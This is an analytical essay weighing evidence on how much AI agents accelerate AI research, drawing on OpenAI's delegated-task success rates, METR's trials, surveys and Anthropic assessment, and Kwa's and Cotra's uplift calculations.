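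OpenAI avoids part of this problem by reporting a separate success rate for each range of task lengths. If researchers move from three-hour tasks to six-hour ones, the rate for either range isn't affected. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers may also learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't changed. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate could affect its figures.

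*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of the use of OpenAI's Codex, provides some evidence that people are delegating harder work. Among people with personal accounts, the share who at least once requested a task that would take a human more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026.

This could partly reflect heavier use. If one request in 200 is for such a long task, someone who makes 10 requests has a 5% chance of including one, and someone who makes 100 has a 39% chance. Ten times as many requests would therefore produce an eightfold rise even if the kind of work stayed the same. The people in that sample were also outside OpenAI, so their habits may differ from those of its researchers.

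Agents' success rates vary with the type of work as well as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). The use of agents for monitoring also grew noticeably between January and August. If agents spent more of their time on monitoring in October than in March, their average success rate would have risen even without better models.

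That shift probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If monitoring and inference code were the only two types of work, and agents had improved at neither, a 23-point rise would require about 43 of every 100 tasks to move from inference code to monitoring. OpenAI could measure the effect directly by giving October's models a sample of March's requests, with the code and data restored to how they were in March.

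### Which parts of research the records cover

Writing inference code, the software that runs large models quickly, is a specialised field, so the low rate for it doesn't apply to programming in general. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) nevertheless reports the rate under a headline about agents stumbling on "core software engineering". OpenAI's staff found agents especially good at another technical job, fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers with such problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

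The records contain little about choosing what to study. OpenAI sorted the tokens agents produced by stage of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every category grew from January to August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. The success rates therefore mostly measure how well agents carry out work that a person has chosen.

OpenAI also interviewed researchers, who still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests agents have begun to contribute ideas, though there were too few interviews to tell how often.

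### Figures from Google and Anthropic

Google has also published data on how its staff use AI, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used these data in the November article criticising benchmark-based forecasts, and the calculations imply an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for delegated work at Google, compared with 12 minutes at OpenAI. The difference is too small to show that Google's agents are worse, because the two companies' staff delegate different work and use different code.

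Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. OpenAI's rates fit this description, since an agent that usually succeeds at monitoring but usually fails at inference code can automate only parts of a project.

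Anthropic instead measures the share of work its models lead. By its count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights each task by the time a person would need. If Claude led one 26-hour project and people did 74 one-hour jobs, Claude's share would be 26%.

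This share can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. It counts work done under supervision, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed. The measure also relies partly on ratings by Claude, which may misjudge its own work.

### How Naam compares benchmarks with real work

Naam argues that forecasters have treated time horizons from benchmarks as if they applied to research inside companies. For the main comparison, Naam matched METR-style horizons, estimated from ECI scores, to the companies' models and divided them by the companies' internal horizons. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

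Naam made two further comparisons. One used the 26.7-hour estimate for the best models on 1 September. The other used AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. Dividing 26.7 hours by Naam's ratios gives the internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the benchmark-based horizons were as follows:

| Source of the benchmark-based horizon | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
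|---|---|---|
| ECI, matched to the company's models | 6.6 h (33 times) | 6.2 h (41 times) |
| ECI, best models on 1 September | 26.7 h (133 times) | 26.7 h (177 times) |
| AI 2027 | 22 h (111 times) | 17 h (114 times) |

The internal figure for OpenAI seems reasonable, since the curve through October's two success rates gives 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. Claude Mythos Preview provides a check on the conversion from the ECI. It had an ECI score of about 161 and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If ECI scores rise 14 points a year and horizons double every 89 to 131 days, each doubling takes roughly 3.4 to 5 points. GPT-6 Astra, at 166, would then have an 80% horizon of about 6 to 9 hours, which fits the matched estimate of 6.6 hours.

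By the same method, a horizon of 26.7 hours would correspond to a score of about 172 to 177, well above GPT-6 Astra's. The 33-fold ratio is therefore much better supported than the 133-fold ratio, but it still depends on a horizon that nobody measured directly.

Even a 33-fold ratio can make the difference in success rates seem larger than it is, because success rates change slowly with task length. A model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours and a curve as steep as Mythos Preview's would complete about 89% of 2.8-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of roughly that length, which is still a large shortfall. At 50% success, the same curve gives a horizon of 37 hours, about 17 times the internal figure of 2.2 hours.

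Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or the METR extrapolations predicted. Between the March and October curves, the 80% horizon also grew slowly, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Naam's conclusion about speed therefore depends heavily on using the 80% horizon.

### Replies from forecasters

Critics have raised three objections, which Naam addresses in an addendum. The first is that the ECI may not be the right measure, which has some merit because the index covers much more than software. GPT-6 Astra scored two points lower on software engineering than overall. Using the lower score would shorten its estimated horizon by about a quarter to a third and reduce the ratio from 33 to between 22 and 25, so most of the gap would remain.

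Another objection is that OpenAI's and Google's records would understate what the best agents can do if Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. The ECI scores from September don't suggest this, as Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points below GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic may have had stronger internal models, but it has not published comparable success rates. Naam criticises the company for this and wants it to report as much detail as OpenAI does.

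*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published 12 days before Naam's article, reaches the opposite conclusion from different evidence. It relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier pace. Mowshowitz writes that, by a "naive extrapolation", fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

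Naam's figures measure how well agents do real tasks now, while METR's estimate measures how fast models are improving on well-defined ones. Agents could fail most day-long tasks and yet be improving quickly. But a forecast that starts from a benchmark horizon of several hours will predict full automation too early if the horizon for real work is only minutes.

The third objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or data that nobody kept. METR's tasks are less likely to have this problem, because people have completed many of them. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, October's success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 43.8% instead of 46% and 35%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44. The companies haven't shown how common such tasks are, but even a modest number can greatly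 lower the measured 80% horizon.

### Why real tasks may be harder

Many delegated tasks have unclear instructions, unlike benchmark tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to find out why last night's run was slow without saying which run or what counts as slow. If the agent guesses wrong and the researcher corrects it, the task no longer counts as completed without help. In March, agents completed 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If more than half of all successes at that length involved an intervention, as in the September data, the total success rate, with or without help, would have been above 26%. The two reports used different methods, so this is only a rough estimate.

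A colleague might understand the same request at once because they know the project. This familiarity also affects the human times, because METR's experts are new to each project. If OpenAI's estimates are for an experienced researcher, and a newcomer would take three times as long, a 6.6-hour task on METR's scale would be a 2.2-hour task on OpenAI's, and the ratio would be 11 instead of 33.

The estimates may also be wrong. If OpenAI's estimates were half the true times, correcting them would double the internal horizon and halve the ratio. METR also relies on estimates for most of its long tasks. But such errors could explain the entire gap only if one set of estimates were off by a factor of 33 relative to the other, which is implausible.

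Success inside a company may also require more than passing tests, and OpenAI's classifier may not judge success consistently. If it misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent would need a true success rate of 87.5% to reach a measured 80%. The same errors would make low rates look too high, so a measured 13% would correspond to a true rate of about 4%. These errors could shorten the measured 80% horizon and make the improvement since March look smaller than it was.

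Several moderate effects could account for most of the gap because they multiply. In an invented example, if newcomers take three times as long and a fifth of the delegated tasks are impossible, the two corrections reduce the ratio from 33 to about four. The companies could measure the real figures by asking staff to complete a random sample of delegated tasks and recording how long each task takes and which ones they can't finish.

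## Trials, surveys and estimates of how much faster researchers work

A trial that assigns people to different models at random can directly measure how much sooner a research project finishes, which success rates for delegated tasks don't show. In METR's November 2026 pilot, everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model a little further. Some participants used Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and others used Fable 5, released in June. METR found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

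This is the most direct evidence that a newer generation speeds up people's technical work, because the participants didn't choose their own model. However, METR describes the note as an unpolished update that has had less review than its research posts. The result also comes from a single task with a fixed goal that a program could measure, so the 1.8 figure doesn't cover choosing a question or interpreting an unclear result.

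A ratio of times can also look larger than the difference in results. If each doubling of working time cut the script's runtime by another ten percentage points, a group that works 1.8 times as fast would finish the eight hours only about nine points ahead. Active time also leaves out the hours when an agent works unattended. If the newer model ran longer by itself, the person would be free to do other things, but the result might not arrive any sooner.

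### Why trials without AI became hard to run

The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. METR had tried to measure that twice before. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%. They used models of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools.

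METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

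If developers keep the tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial, the trial can miss much of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 70 of them and reduces the other 30 to half an hour each. The total falls from 200 hours to 155, a saving of 22%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 30 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 9%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It also had trouble measuring time, because some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while they waited.

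The November pilot avoids most of these problems. Everyone gets an AI model, so nobody has to go back to working by hand, and there is only one task, so nobody can hold tasks back. But the 1.8 compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so calculating the total uplift also requires knowing how much faster Opus 4.6 makes people than working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the figure for Fable 5 would be 1.8.

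### Faster tasks and more valuable work

People also change what they do when AI makes some tasks quicker, so "uplift" can mean more than one thing. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks (those people would do without AI), uplift in the value of their work, and uplift on new tasks (those they choose once they have AI). METR expects uplift to be lowest on old tasks and highest on new ones.

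For example, if a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four on other work, and AI makes the coding four times as fast, the old day's work takes five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6. If the researcher still codes for four hours, a day's work includes four times as much code and would have taken 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5. The value of a day's work rises by a factor between these two, because four times as much code isn't worth four times as much when the amount of other work stays the same. Under a common economic formula that gives coding and other work equal weight, the value doubles.

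A survey that asks people how much faster they work will therefore tend to overstate how much more they achieve. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about gains in both the speed and the value of their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median gains ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2. Respondents put their gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

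These figures are probably too high. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people, and its participants overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. They thought they worked 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.4. If METR's respondents did the same, a reported doubling of speed would really be a 1.4-fold increase. The respondents' figures also rose about 1.5-fold in a year, and that growth would be right even if they overstated their speed, as long as they did so by the same factor each time. But the comparison depends on how well they remember working with the previous year's models.

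METR also looked at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI.

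Self-reports from Anthropic are higher and have risen quickly. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 there reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a post by wunan. A reader of the post didn't believe the figures and cited METR's trial. By March 2026, the median in Anthropic's staff survey was 4x. In November, staff were informally reporting about 12x. The early surveys had fewer than 20 respondents, and the questions and groups changed, so the sixfold rise doesn't measure how much the actual gains grew. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work instead of asking people about their own speed.

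### An estimate from the amount of code

Records of finished work don't depend on people's memories. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much more research the extra code could represent, though some colleagues disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

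The simplest version uses the same economic formula as the example above:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Output would rise as much if researchers did everything 2.83 times as fast.

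The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting them. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 1 in the formula above. At 0, extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. For other values of σ, Kwa calculates uplift as

uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

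where g is how many times as much code a researcher writes per hour. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code implies for different values of σ, again with β at one half.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
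| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes, even when code is a poor substitute for other work. If σ is 0.5, researchers gain little from extra code and move most of their coding time to other work. For them to produce eight times as much code in the time that remains, AI must have made coding 23 times as fast. The extra time for other work makes up for the low value of the extra code. At σ = 0, an eightfold rise would be impossible, because researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code.

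Kwa's result is stable across values of σ because it starts from the amount of code rather than coding speed. If researchers wrote code eight times as fast per hour, the uplift would be 2.83 at σ = 1, 2.18 at σ = 0.5 and 1.78 at σ = 0. The method therefore depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that produces the most research. If they write extra code because it's fun to do with an agent, the amount of code is a much weaker guide to its value.

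The share of time spent coding affects the uplift estimate far more than σ does. If researchers used to spend a third of their time on code instead of half, the simple formula gives an uplift of 2. At a quarter, it gives 1.7. Kwa thinks one half is reasonable but is quite uncertain.

The new code may also be worth less per line than the old. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Adjusting for this as well lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some code would never have been worth writing by hand, such as a tool that maps a project's dependencies. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains adds nothing, the real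 increase is 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6.

The basic calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, the estimated uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and Kwa thinks the true figure would be below 2 only if the data had very large problems.

The change in uplift over time may be more reliable than its level. Code per person was 2.5 times the old amount in late 2025, when Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and eight times by the second quarter of 2026, when they had Mythos Preview. The simple formula gives uplifts of 1.58 and 2.83 for those periods, so researchers became about 1.8 times as productive from the first to the second. The wordiness of AI code doesn't affect this ratio if it was the same in both periods. METR's pilot found the same ratio between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which is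 in the same model class as Mythos. The exact match is probably a coincidence, but both methods suggest a large gain over roughly the same change of models, at least for work that is largely coding.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can write more code and work faster without their company developing better models sooner. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and using AI to write code faster doesn't shorten a training run. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined whether development at Anthropic had accelerated. The team conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

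METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unlike the original, it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

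This interval covers only one way of analysing the data. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the second is right, 1.4 could be too low.

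The estimate is the ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one, so it depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If better data then showed that the earlier pace was 13 points a year, the ratio would fall to about 1.5, even though the recent pace was unchanged.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If it accounts for 80% of the extra speed, a 1.9-fold pace would have been about 1.7-fold with AI alone, and a 1.4-fold pace would have been about 1.3-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training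 without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said this information could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding either.

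METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free tokens. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for slower progress. Those circumstances give Anthropic reasons to care how fast it appears to be moving, but they don't show which way the evidence might be biased.

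Anthropic's own estimate was closer to METR's than its public statements suggested. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

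### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If the growth in compute hasn't changed, better methods have to provide all of the acceleration. If each source used to contribute half of the progress, progress in methods must become three times as fast for the overall rate to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods used to contribute two thirds, progress in methods must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how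 much of it is due to AI.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power follows its old trend, making researchers 4 times faster only doubles the rate of progress in methods. Making that progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires an uplift of 4 to 9, the square of the speedup. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report.

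Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy, which requires a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic says it may meet the threshold imminently. The difference between 1.9 and a doubling is small compared with the width of the interval. It matters more whether the faster pace can compound, with each model helping to develop the next one sooner, and Cotra thinks it could do so extremely quickly.

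The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it seems, because staff who report a 12-fold uplift may be thinking of how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is uplift on new tasks. For the earlier example of a researcher who splits the day equally between coding and other work, AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast to give a 12-fold uplift on new tasks. The value of the work would then be multiplied by the square root of 23, or about 4.8. In Cotra's calculation, an uplift of 4.8 would make overall progress only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

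Kwa's estimate, an uplift of 2.5, leads to a lower figure still. It would speed up progress in methods by a factor of about 1.6 and overall progress by 1.3 to 1.4, close to METR's estimate with all developers included. Kwa's estimate isn't a fair test of the 1.9, though, because its data end in June, before Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and cover only AI's help with code.

### The case for a smaller acceleration

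A sceptic can accept METR's measurements and still doubt that research has become twice as fast. Mowshowitz, who finds the acceleration unsurprising, acknowledges that the results for released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. The estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. Those models provide the strongest evidence for a steady acceleration, and leaving them out would miss real progress, but outsiders can't test them.

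Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, with 80% of the extra speed due to AI, would be only slightly above that range.

The AECI also measures well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated. Hong found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October. Both results are consistent with an acceleration, but they make it harder to believe that the typical researcher gets as much done in a day with AI as in ten days without it.

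The sceptical reading has weaknesses too. METR's staff saw the evidence that Anthropic removed and still concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and METR's pilot found a large speed-up without using benchmark scores. An acceleration of 1.3 to 1.5 times would fit the public evidence at least as well as a doubling, but it would still mean that AI had noticeably sped up AI development.

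### Circular evidence

Another problem with using benchmark progress to show that AI speeds up research is that it assumes higher benchmark scores make models better at research, which is still in doubt. The argument is that newer models score higher, so they help researchers more, so the next models improve faster. But METR's public evidence for faster research is itself a faster rise in benchmark scores, measured by AECI.

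A company's scores could start rising twice as fast because agents help its researchers find better training methods, or because it spends far more on practice problems that resemble the benchmarks while its researchers work no faster than before. The curve would look the same in both cases, so an analyst who assumed that AI had caused the acceleration would, in the second case, credit the agents with a large uplift that didn't exist. Cotra's tenfold estimate depends on the same assumption. It is how much AI must have helped if AI caused the doubling, so it can't be used as evidence that AI caused it.

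The argument isn't entirely circular, because Anthropic's researchers are trying to produce better models. If they produce them sooner, their research has sped up in at least one useful sense, whatever the cause. The argument is a much weaker guide to research in a field like biology, where the product isn't a model and a capabilities index can't measure progress.

Some measurements would distinguish the two imaginary companies, such as how much computing power researchers need to train a model to a given validation loss on ordinary text. Better training methods would reduce the computing power needed, but practice problems that resemble benchmarks would do little to reduce it. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, so its case based on private information may be less circular than its public one.

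A company could also run its own trial by giving each new model to a random half of its teams two weeks early, then having people who don't know which teams had it judge the work from those two weeks. This avoids taking away a model that teams already use, which would reduce the output of a team that works 1.8 times as fast with it by about 44%. Many researchers would also object to losing the model, as METR's developers did.
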